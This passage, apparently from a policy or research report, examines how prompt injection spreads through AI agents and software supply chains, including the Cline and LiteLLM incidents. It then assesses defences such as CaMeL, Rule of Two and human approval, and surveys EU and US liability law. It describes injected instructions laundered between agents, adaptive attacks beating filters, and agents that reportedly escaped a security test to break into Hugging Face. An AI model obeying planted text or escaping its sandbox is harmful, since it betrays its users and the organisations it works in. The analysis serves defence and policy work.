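Prompt injection also has no equivalent of withdrawing a bad version. PyPI ended the exposure to the malicious LiteLLM releases by blocking them, but blocking one hostile message leaves the model open to others. However, developers of hosted models can improve a model for all its users at once, whereas Microsoft in 2017 had to wait for millions of owners to install its fix. Companies that run their own copies of a model still have to update them.

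### An old problem or a new one

In software development, there is a strong case for treating prompt injection as another way to start a familiar kind of supply-chain attack. No one has shown that TeamPCP deceived a model to get from Trivy to LiteLLM. Replacing every stolen credential, keeping the publishing tokens away from the scanner, or pinning Trivy to an exact version could have stopped the attack from spreading. Similar mistakes at Cline allowed one malicious bug report to lead to a compromised release. Companies that fix these mistakes will limit the damage from many kinds of attack, including new kinds of prompt injection.

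The speed of AI agents is a weaker argument for a new problem than it first appears. Hackerbot-claw could search for weaknesses around the clock, and an agent that revises its own attacks saves its owner a lot of work. But ordinary scripts are fast enough once an attacker has the credentials. OpenSourceMalware reports that TeamPCP's campaign poisoned more than 64 packages in under a minute. The attackers also had nearly three weeks between the theft at Trivy and the malicious release, so they benefited more from slow repairs than from fast software.

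The argument about reach is better. Agents and the programs that connect them collect credentials in one place, and Trend Micro points out that they make valuable victims even when attackers weren't looking for AI companies. CloudSEK describes a case in which the malicious LiteLLM arrived as a component of other software, through a plugin in an AI code editor, so the developer could have been exposed without choosing to install LiteLLM.

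Agents also connect incoming messages to a company's files, which ordinary supply chains leave separate. Before people gave agents access to their accounts, the sender of an email usually had to persuade the reader to act or exploit a flaw in the reader's software. The historical comparison is weakest here, because a company may have protected its software releases well and still let every incoming message reach an agent that can open its files.

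For software pipelines, the evidence so far favours the first view. Agents have added entry points and places for malware to hide, but it still spreads mostly through stolen credentials and automatic installation. For office and browser agents, the second view is more plausible, although the evidence comes mainly from experiments. The evidence that the problem has changed would be much stronger if one injected agent caused an outbreak among agents at several other organisations without using stolen passwords or ordinary malware.

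## Tests of measures that stop one compromise from spreading

Some defences make it less likely that planted text will redirect an agent. Others assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what the attacker can do next. These limits matter more for cascades, because an agent that lacks a permission cannot misuse it, no matter how many hostile bug reports it reads.

### Making the first injection less likely

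To try to prevent injections, developers can mark outside text in the prompt or repeat the user's request after it. They can also train the model on sample attacks until it learns to ignore instructions from the wrong source. Another option is to add a filter, usually a small classifier that blocks any incoming text resembling an injection.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences of these and similar kinds, two of them aimed at jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, often against fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers, which try a text and revise it based on the result. A defence that repeats the user's request had held the success rate to as little as 1%, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against one defence based on training,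 the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

The attackers saw each filter's confidence score after every attempt, which real attackers rarely do. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker only a count of successes and six rounds of revision. PIGuard had blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the revised attacks still succeeded. The success rate was 17% when the user spelled out the whole task and 54% when the user told the agent to do whatever some outside text listed. In the second case, a hostile instruction can pass for an ordinary item on the list, so a filter has little to detect. An agent told to "deal with new bug reports" faces much the same problem.

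GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of newer models at Google DeepMind. Sixteen attacking agents shared notes and built on each other's best attempts, making up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. When the attackers ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted every attack in only one scenario. Gemini 4 Argon itself resisted every attack in 87 scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66 after 320. Against attackers running on three weaker Gemini models, it had resisted every attack in all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts. Some of a new model's apparent robustness may therefore last only until attackers can use an equally capable model.

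The failures in 34 scenarios don't mean that real attacks would do harm a third of the time. The attackers' goals were mostly harmless actions unrelated to the task, such as logging a blood pressure reading during a tutoring booking, and a model might refuse something more obviously dangerous. The attackers also got partial credit for near misses, and the researchers had switched off the protections that Google runs outside the model. Training and filtering are still worth having because they stop careless attackers and make careful ones work harder, but a pipeline that depends on them alone will probably fail against a patient attacker.

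### Separating the planner from the reader

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Following this rule does not require anyone to recognise an attack. The paper describes six designs that follow it to different degrees.

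In the most restrictive design, the agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A looser design lets the agent see results, but only after it has committed to its actions. If asked to send today's schedule to the boss, the agent commits to reading the calendar and emailing that one address. A hostile calendar entry can then change what the email says, but not who receives it. Another design gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which may return only a number or a yes-or-no answer. A hostile invoice can make the answer about itself false, but it can't affect how the system handles the other invoices.

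CaMeL, a system from 2025, combines a fixed plan with a separate reader. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but no outside content. It writes a short program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step involves understanding outside text, such as summarising a web page, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools.
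3. The interpreter stores the second model's answer under a name. The planner can refer to the name but never sees the answer.
4. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before using a tool. A policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone without permission to read it.

Under CaMeL, a planted instruction can spoil the summary but can't add a step to the program. CaMeL gives much less protection against false facts, such as the forged records in Wang and Mannby's experiment, because the program is meant to carry facts from the reader to the user.

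The main drawback is reduced flexibility. *Twin Agent* (2026) explains that the planner writes its plan before the documents are read, so it can't use what they reveal unless the system lets it replan. On a benchmark of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

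Other tests found larger performance losses. *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini but completed only 30% of ordinary tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) found that it took 82 seconds per task, compared with six seconds without protection. Both papers promote rival systems, and one of CaMeL's inventors worked on the Peters-Gill study, so the true loss may lie between their results. It also seems to shrink as models improve.

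### When agents hand work to one another

CaMeL protects one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applications. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the orchestrator both handled the planted text as data. But the orchestrator pasted the summary, which included that text, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planner treated the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and added the email to the outsider.

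This is the laundering that Triedman and colleagues found, and it happened even though every agent was secure on its own. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that some user request will open this route in any such system where a tool returns untrusted text and the agents are flexible enough to use one tool's result in a request to another.

The remedy splits each hand-off into a written request, which may contain nothing that came from a tool, and everything else, which is passed as data that the receiving planner can't see. Each of five models was tested against 949 attacks. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and none with the split. The split lowered task completion on the professional benchmark by another 3.2 points. The attacks were fairly weak, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without protection, so the proof and the design are better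 evidence for the split than its zero success rate for attacks.

Another drawback of tracking where data came from is that restrictions accumulate in large systems. An agent that has read a confidential file counts as confidential from then on, and so does any agent that receives its output. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with 20-step tasks and no real models. When four of the steps involved sensitive tools, the share of restricted steps was about five percentage points higher if agents sent all messages through an orchestrator than if they contacted each other directly. Keeping the sensitive tools with a few dedicated agents helped but did not solve the problem.

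Direct links reduce these restrictions because fewer agents have to relay sensitive data. But operators then have more links to watch, and the extra links can help a worm spread if agents copy messages to every agent they are linked to. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems will need a way to lift restrictions safely. Attackers would then have a reason to target the person or system that decides when to lift them.

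A test from September 2026 combined several measures on a single system of six agents. It covered 14 attack routes: three through the user's input, four through the output of tools, four through messages between agents, and three through the orchestrator. The agents' prompts already contained written rules. Even so, two-thirds of the agents overstepped their role in at least one way, and 43% of the injections through tool output succeeded. Four further measures then cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%:

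- Signing messages and recording their origin reduced successful injections between agents by 91%.
- Cleaning what goes into and out of each agent reduced successful indirect injections by 78%.
- Giving each agent only the tools for its role ended privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains powers that the first agent lacks.
- Watching for unusual messages between agents caught 84% of attempted cascades.

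These effects are large, but they come from one system, and the overall figure depends on the mix of attacks. An attacker who knew about the four measures might do better. A signature proves which agent sent a message, so it stops impersonation, but it doesn't stop laundering because the agent that signed the message may itself be under an attacker's influence. Even at a 4.2% success rate, an attacker who can try many times could still succeed.

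### Withholding one of three powers

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for designers. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties:

- It reads untrusted input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An email assistant that can read untrusted mail, search the inbox and send messages could follow instructions in a hostile message and send the inbox's contents to the attacker. Its designer could let it read only mail from trusted senders, keep it away from the real inbox, or let it send only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft. An agent's abilities may also change partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then have outside communication turned off before it opens internal files.

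The rule is easy to apply, but Meta gives no measurements of how well it works. It is also easy to apply too narrowly, because it has to cover everything that the agent's output can influence. Cline's sorting agent read strangers' text and could write to a shared cache, but it had no access to the publishing tokens. A designer who looked only at that agent might have concluded that it had two of the three properties. The release workflow had the third, access to the tokens, and it loaded files from the same cache.

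Least privilege, an older and broader principle, gives each component only the permissions it needs. Progent applies it to agents. A model writes a policy for the task, and ordinary software blocks any tool call the policy doesn't allow. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Progent's designers measured attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% under adaptive attack. Ma and colleagues measured 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini and a loss of at most seven points on ordinary tasks.

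CaMeL is stricter than Progent and costs more. *CapLite* (2026) tested both with small models, and 676 attacks got past Progent while only 20 of 13,935 got past CaMeL. But under attack, agents completed 41% of their tasks with Progent and about 29% with CaMeL. The paper's own design, CapLite, stopped every attack and completed as many tasks as CaMeL at less than a fifth of the cost.

Permissions that cover a whole system are often too coarse. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it may take there. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested a sandbox combined with a gate that checks each action. Attack success fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the gate refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. The sandbox provided a substantial part of the protection, which is consistent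 with the AgentWorm experiment, where a sandbox stopped the worm completely.

### Credentials, provenance and delay

The measures that protect a software release have a longer history, but most of the evidence for them comes from incidents, not experiments.

With trusted publishing, a project no longer stores a long-lived token. The package registry checks that a request comes from the project's own release workflow and then issues a credential that soon expires. A thief who waited two weeks to use the credential, as Cline's attacker apparently did, would be too late. But trusted publishing doesn't help if the old tokens still work, as at Cline, or if an attacker controls the workflow while it runs.

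The check itself can also be faulty. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw in npm's version, which identified a project by its name instead of its permanent ID number. An attacker could therefore publish without stealing any credential, presumably by taking over a name the real project had given up. The security company Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages. GitHub released a fix on October 2, 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report. Bloom also estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer, and up to about 350 on a developer's. People can't inspect that many by hand, so automatic checks have to work.

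Signed provenance is a tamper-proof record of the source code and workflow that produced a package. If installers check the record, they can reject a package that someone uploaded from outside that workflow with a stolen token. Yang and colleagues want similar checks on the tools that agents pick up while running.

A provenance record doesn't help detect an attack that compromises the genuine pipeline. SolarWinds signed its altered product, and if an injected agent plants a file that the release workflow uses, the record will still correctly list the official workflow. Provenance still limits attackers to compromising the pipeline itself and gives investigators a place to start. To detect tampering inside the pipeline, someone has to rebuild the package on separate machines and compare the results. This works only if the same source always produces the same package, and it won't reveal malicious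 code in the source.

Users can also wait before installing new versions. The malicious LiteLLM releases were available for about two and a half hours, Cline's for eight, and the altered Trivy workflow step for about twelve. Waiting a day would have protected users from all three, but not from the SolarWinds compromise, which went unnoticed for months.

But a delay also holds back urgent security fixes, and it helps only if someone finds the problem in the meantime. A scanner flagged the Cline release within 14 minutes. The LiteLLM malware was discovered because it crashed a computer that had installed it, so if everyone had waited, it might have stayed hidden longer.

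### People who approve without reading

Many of these designs rely on a person to approve the riskiest actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file and then ask to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

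Volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary approval prompt, and 32.5% when they saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions. When the screen also stated the combined effect of those actions, they approved 24.2%, although the difference between the last two rates could easily be chance. With this last screen, volunteers took about twice as long as with the ordinary prompt (33 seconds against 16) and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (86% against 92%). Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay alert, so someone who sees one attack in 10,000 requests would probably do worse.

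In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues let software block actions using the same kind of record. For one agent, the share of unsafe actions that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. It seems better to let software decide the cases it can decide reliably than to ask a person.

Reviewers' attention may also fade with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. The approval rate rose from 30% in the first half of their reviews to 37% in the second half, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of code written by people did not rise over the same months. Yu and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had improved, but the drop in comments suggests that reviewers were also looking less closely.

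Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines, not growing trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be supervising in a different way. Still, people will probably review requests more carefully when a project sends two a month than when it sends a hundred a day.

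### Keeping a bug report away from a release

The open-source project whose agent sorts public bug reports can block a hostile report at any of the five points the report must pass to reach users.

| What the attack needs | Measure that blocks it | What the project or its users lose |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's report starts the agent | Only a maintainer can start the agent, after reading the report | Instant sorting of new reports |
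| The agent acts on the planted text | A model without tools chooses one label from a fixed list | Searches for the cause, written replies |
| The agent changes files that the release workflow reuses | The release workflow builds from reviewed code and loads nothing the agent can write | Some build speed |
| The release workflow publishes the package | The workflow has no way to publish, and a maintainer checks and uploads each release | Nightly and unattended releases |
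| Users' computers install the package | Installers wait several days | Fast security fixes |

The third measure is probably the best place to start, because slower builds are a small drawback. But it blocks only that route. If the agent can also get a review agent to approve a code change, the hostile code will get in as reviewed code. The second measure blocks both routes, provided that no label starts a more powerful workflow. The first and fourth depend on a maintainer reading carefully, and the last depends on someone detecting the attack in time.

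A coding agent can't do without its tools so easily. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for such agents, a separate model converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. Hardly any hostile instructions would get through, but the agent would also lose the explanations and examples, which are often the most useful part of the documentation.

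### Which measures people use

The strongest designs don't seem to be the most widely used. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared approval systems and found that most products in use show a bare command and ask for permission. Systems that adjust their checks to the risk of an action seemed likely to provide security with fewer interruptions, but as of May 2026 no product used them. Developers are aware of approval fatigue, which according to *Let the Agent Do It?* was part of Anthropic's reason for adding an automatic mode to Claude Code. There is little public evidence on how many companies use CaMeL or similar designs.

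Default settings probably affect more projects than advice does. Few OpenClaw users seem to turn on its optional sandbox, whereas the main Claude Code action, which keeps strangers out by default, was rarely exploitable. When GitHub restricted its cache and npm stopped running installation scripts, they protected many projects whose maintainers had done nothing.

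## Who is legally responsible when damage passes through several organisations

An organisation that skips these protections saves time and money, but people further along the chain often bear the losses. Liability law is partly meant to correct this by making whoever causes harm pay for it. This is easiest when one careless party injures one victim. In a cascade, several organisations contribute to the harm, the attacker is often unknown, and many victims have no contract with whoever made the first mistake. Their losses are often purely financial, such as the cost of a week spent replacing credentials.

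*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, explains that an organisation that runs every agent in a system can change any of them. When agents from different organisations interact, however, some failures cannot be controlled by any one organisation. A court may then find that no single party could have prevented all of the damage, though several could each have prevented part of it.

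### What a victim has to prove

Most claims between strangers are for negligence. The victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. The American judge Learned Hand suggested a formula for reasonable care in 1947. A precaution is worth taking if its burden B is less than PL, the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose that checking whether an old publishing token still works costs $200 in staff time, and that skipping the check carries a one in a thousand chance of $1 million in damage. PL is $1,000, so skipping the check is careless. (These numbers are invented, and courts rarely have real ones.)

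The harm must also be foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person would have expected that kind of harm, even if not the exact way it happened. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that if break-ins by autonomous agents become more common, victims will find it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable. The same should apply to prompt injection. A company that let strangers instruct an agent in 2023 could say that few people knew the danger, but that excuse is much weaker after the attack on Cline.

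An attacker's crime can break the causal link between someone's carelessness and the loss. The main exception is when the conduct was careless because it risked such a crime. For example, a warehouse owner who leaves the gate open at night can't escape liability by blaming the thief. This exception fits the start of the Cline attack well, because the danger of letting strangers command an agent is that one of them will misuse it. It fits less well after several more steps. If the attacker had stolen a Cline user's passwords and then robbed that user's customers, Cline could argue more plausibly that the customers' losses were too remote.

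Another obstacle is that, in many legal systems, careless people don't have to compensate strangers for purely economic loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. In the standard English example, *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned from four more batches during the power cut. The rule protects defendants from almost unlimited claims, since one cut cable can cost hundreds of businesses money. One bad software release can do the same to thousands, so much of the damage from a cascade may go uncompensated even when everyone agrees who was careless.

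### The EU's new rules on defective products

Product liability lets a victim claim compensation without proving carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends it to software, including AI systems, and replaces rules from 1985. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. It exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, such as a volunteer's free package. Software that a company gives away as part of its business probably isn't exempt.

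A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider foreseeable use, the effect of connected products, and cybersecurity requirements, so they will have to decide how much resistance to prompt injection people are entitled to expect. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a model that resists fewer attacks than its rival might still not be defective. Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence looks weak for prompt injection, since security researchers were already discussing it in 2022.

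It is less clear whether a well-known weakness that nobody can fully remove counts as a defect. Claimants may do better by challenging the design around the model. A browser agent that forwards a user's emails to a stranger without asking is easier to call defective, because a safer design was available.

Several of the directive's rules suit cascades well:

- If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them. That company can then try to recover shares from the others. If one has gone bankrupt, the victim still gets everything.
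- An outsider's contribution doesn't reduce what the victim receives, so a manufacturer can't deduct the attacker's share.
- A manufacturer that still controls a product's updates remains responsible for defects in those updates, and for failing to supply security updates.
- A contract can't take away the victim's claim.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It must also presume a defect, or the link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

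The range of losses is much narrower. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for injury, damage to property that isn't purely professional, or the destruction or corruption of private data. If one of these occurs, the victim can also recover the financial losses that follow from it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) accordingly notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will answer for destroyed private data but not for lost money. Applied to things that an injected agent might do, the categories seem to give these results:

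| What the agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a family's photos | Yes |
| Sends private emails to a stranger | Probably not, because copying data neither destroys nor corrupts it |
| Transfers money out of a user's bank account | No |
| Deletes a company's customer records | No |
| Leaks a token that lets an attacker into a company's cloud | No |

Data protection law may help in the second case, and national negligence or contract law may help in the others. But the directive would have done little for the victims of the Trivy or Salesloft attacks, who were mostly organisations whose data was stolen.

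The rules will also take effect at different times in different countries. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their national laws. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to a coalition press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Private parties normally can't sue each other under a directive until a country has passed its own law, so victims in late countries may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

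National laws will differ even once they are finished. Finland plans to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany largely keeps it. The directive covers products that reach the market after December 8, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a later update may bring an older product under the new rules. Agents get frequent updates, so many older ones may soon be covered.

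The European Commission also proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October in which the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, said that several members of the European Parliament see a gap that leaves businesses as well as the public without full protection. The directive's limits support their concern about businesses.

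### The position in the United States

No US federal law defined responsibility for an AI disaster as of April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Victims have to rely mainly on state law and older federal statutes. American product liability is also less strict than its reputation suggests. Since 1998, influential guidance has advised judges to weigh the risks of a product's design against its usefulness, a test closer to negligence than to strict liability, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Claimants usually have to point to a reasonable safer design. If an agent was compromised by prompt injection, they could propose CaMeL as that design, and the developer could reply that it makes agents less useful.

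A writer for the Institute for Law & AI expects courts to ask narrow questions about negligence. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether they should have bought a lighter car. In an AI case, a court would similarly ask whether the company followed established safety practices, and would be unlikely to ask whether the company should have built such a system. In a case like Cline's, a court would therefore focus far more on the unanswered warnings and the wrong token than on the decision to sell a model that can treat a stranger's text as an instruction.

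Victims of a break-in might also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether it applies to a company whose agent breaks in without human instruction. The law requires intent. In a prompt injection, the attacker clearly has it, but the company whose agent was hijacked probably doesn't.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a security test and broke into Hugging Face, which led to the best-known lawsuit over agents, though it doesn't involve injection. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order against further unauthorised access and isn't asking for money. OpenAI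 calls the suit "completely without merit". *California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards allowed autonomous AI agents* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes a second suit, by the state, but ChatGPT wrote that analysis, so it is weak evidence. Neither case would settle who pays when an outsider redirects a customer's agent. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

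Lawmakers have proposed different approaches to AI liability. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones. Tech Newsday reports that OpenAI backed a state bill in 2026 to limit liability for catastrophic harm. By October, according to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman was suggesting liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. These positions could be compatible, depending on the details, but would lead to very different payments after a large cascade.

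### What the contracts exclude

Contracts often decide who is liable before any of these doctrines apply. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for users outside Europe, capped its liability at $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever was higher. Cline publishes its code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides software "as is" and excludes nearly all liability unless the law requires otherwise. The Future of Life Institute (2026) objects that AI developers use contracts with businesses to shift responsibility to smaller companies that can hardly test or repair the underlying model.

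ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October 2026 that they will bear any losses that result from giving an agent their login details. American payment rules normally protect people from unauthorised transfers, but that protection is weaker if they gave someone else access to the account. A transfer caused by prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into either case, because the customer authorised the agent but not the transfer.

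Disclaimers generally bind only those who agreed to them, so a stranger whose data leaks can still sue, although the rule on economic loss may block the claim. Many courts also refuse to enforce disclaimers against claims of gross negligence, which is an extreme lack of care. Delta Air Lines is relying on this in its suit over the CrowdStrike failure of 2024. A finding of gross negligence could make a large difference, because Delta puts its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike has argued that their contract caps its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, but that ruling only let the case continue.

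### Who should pay

People who want clearer rules disagree about who should be responsible. One option is the deployer, who decides what an agent may read and do. JPMorgan applies this idea to individuals in its warning that whoever hands over the login details accepts the risk. Deployers can remove a dangerous permission without anyone's help, and they often lose little by doing so. After the February attack, Cline decided to limit any future automation to reading, with no shell access. If deployers don't have to pay for the damage when they grant too much access, they have less reason to be careful.

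The case for holding deployers liable is weaker when they can't judge the danger. Developers who copied GitHub's flawed template for summarising bug reports were following the advice of a supplier that knew more than they did. A person who installs a browser agent knows even less, and usually can't change how it keeps websites apart. Many deployers also couldn't pay for the damage from a large cascade, so holding them liable would do little to compensate the victims.

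Others want the model's developer to pay. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, argues that the developers of the most powerful models should face strict liability for catastrophic harm, so they would pay even if they had been careful. The Future of Life Institute, which published the proposal, adds that victims can't prove a fault in design and training decisions that stay inside the laboratory. In the European debate, the Green politician Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. Developers are also well placed to reduce the risk, since a better model protects all its users.

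Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member of the same parliament, replies that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. That is a weak answer on compensation, because fining a company doesn't repay its victims. A better reply is that the developer of a general-purpose model rarely knows what permissions a customer will give the model. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could also curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses, since a developer that has to pay for whatever customers do with its model has a reason to sell the finished service itself. A rule limited to catastrophes would leave out nearly every incident so far.

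*Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner, 2006) argues that internet providers should be liable for harm from malicious code. Lichtman and Posner reason that the people who write the code are often beyond the reach of the law, while providers can detect and block it for everyone. Code hosts and package registries are in a similar position today, as GitHub and npm showed when they tightened their defaults.

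However, a platform that is liable for every malicious package might block or delay far too many harmless ones, and small projects without a known company behind them would probably suffer most. American law also shields online services from most liability for material that others post. The EU directive applies to a platform only in limited circumstances, for instance if consumers buy from traders through it and it fails to identify the supplier within a month of a victim's request. npm's distribution of free packages probably doesn't qualify.

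A last group of proposals would hold several parties responsible together. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which stays dangerous even when everyone is careful. Under the rules for such activities, the company that hosts a model and the customer who uses it might each be liable for the whole loss. Juries would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a fast-moving field, or victims identify which organisation in the chain was the weak point. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes a milder form of shared responsibility, in which governments require developers, hosts, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control.

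Porcaro concedes that courts have applied the dynamite rule to physical harm, not to stolen data or financial loss. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should ...* argues that strict liability for advanced AI has serious gaps, often rests on faulty analogies and is unlikely to be adopted. When every defendant is liable for the full damage, the richest one also tends to pay, however small its part was. OpenAI's version avoids this, but it brings back the difficulty of proving which organisation failed to secure what.

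### Dividing responsibility for the Cline attack

The attack on Cline shows how much depends on the choice between these positions. Here is the case against each party and its best answer:

| Party | Case for making it pay | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | It let strangers command an agent, left a warning unanswered and kept the exposed token active | Someone else committed the crime |
| Anthropic, maker of the model and the workflow tool | Its model apparently followed a hostile title | Its tool kept strangers out by default, and Cline turned that off |
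| GitHub, the code host | Its cache let a low-trust workflow affect a release | Cline could have kept its release workflows away from the cache |
| npm, the registry | It still accepted long-lived tokens, and a management page didn't list the exposed one | The token was valid |
| The attacker | Publishing the altered package was deliberate | None, but nobody has publicly identified the attacker |
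| Users who updated automatically | Waiting a day would have protected them | Security experts tell people to install updates promptly |

If the organisation that granted the permissions is responsible, Cline is liable. If the model's supplier is responsible, Anthropic is liable, even though its customer had disabled the protection that would have kept the attacker out. If the organisation that could have stopped the spread is responsible, GitHub is liable; it owns npm and so appears in the table twice. Under joint liability, a victim could claim the full amount from any of these companies, which would then have to settle their shares among themselves.

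On the known facts, Cline bears most of the responsibility. It made several separate mistakes that were easy to correct, and it had a detailed warning. GitHub and npm bear some responsibility because their defaults made those mistakes more dangerous. The case against Anthropic is the weakest. Responsibility could easily fall differently for a browser agent, where one company often chooses both the model and its permissions, and the user can change neither.

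A lawsuit would be harder to win than this suggests. A claimant would first have to show that the token probably leaked through the injection, or at least through Cline's carelessness, and the public evidence for the theft is circumstantial. Cline's admission that it left the exposed token active would help. But the damages would be small. If each of the 4,000 downloads had taken someone 15 minutes to clean up, at $60 an hour, the total would be $60,000, or $15 each, which is too little for almost anyone to sue over.

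This is a problem for anyone who relies on lawsuits to prevent cascades, because the same access could have delivered a password stealer. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that ordinary damages are inadequate after such near misses. It proposes that when a smaller accident reveals a risk too large to insure, the AI developer should pay for having created that risk. Applying this to a company like Cline would give it a much stronger reason to test its tokens, but a court would have to set damages for an attack that never happened.

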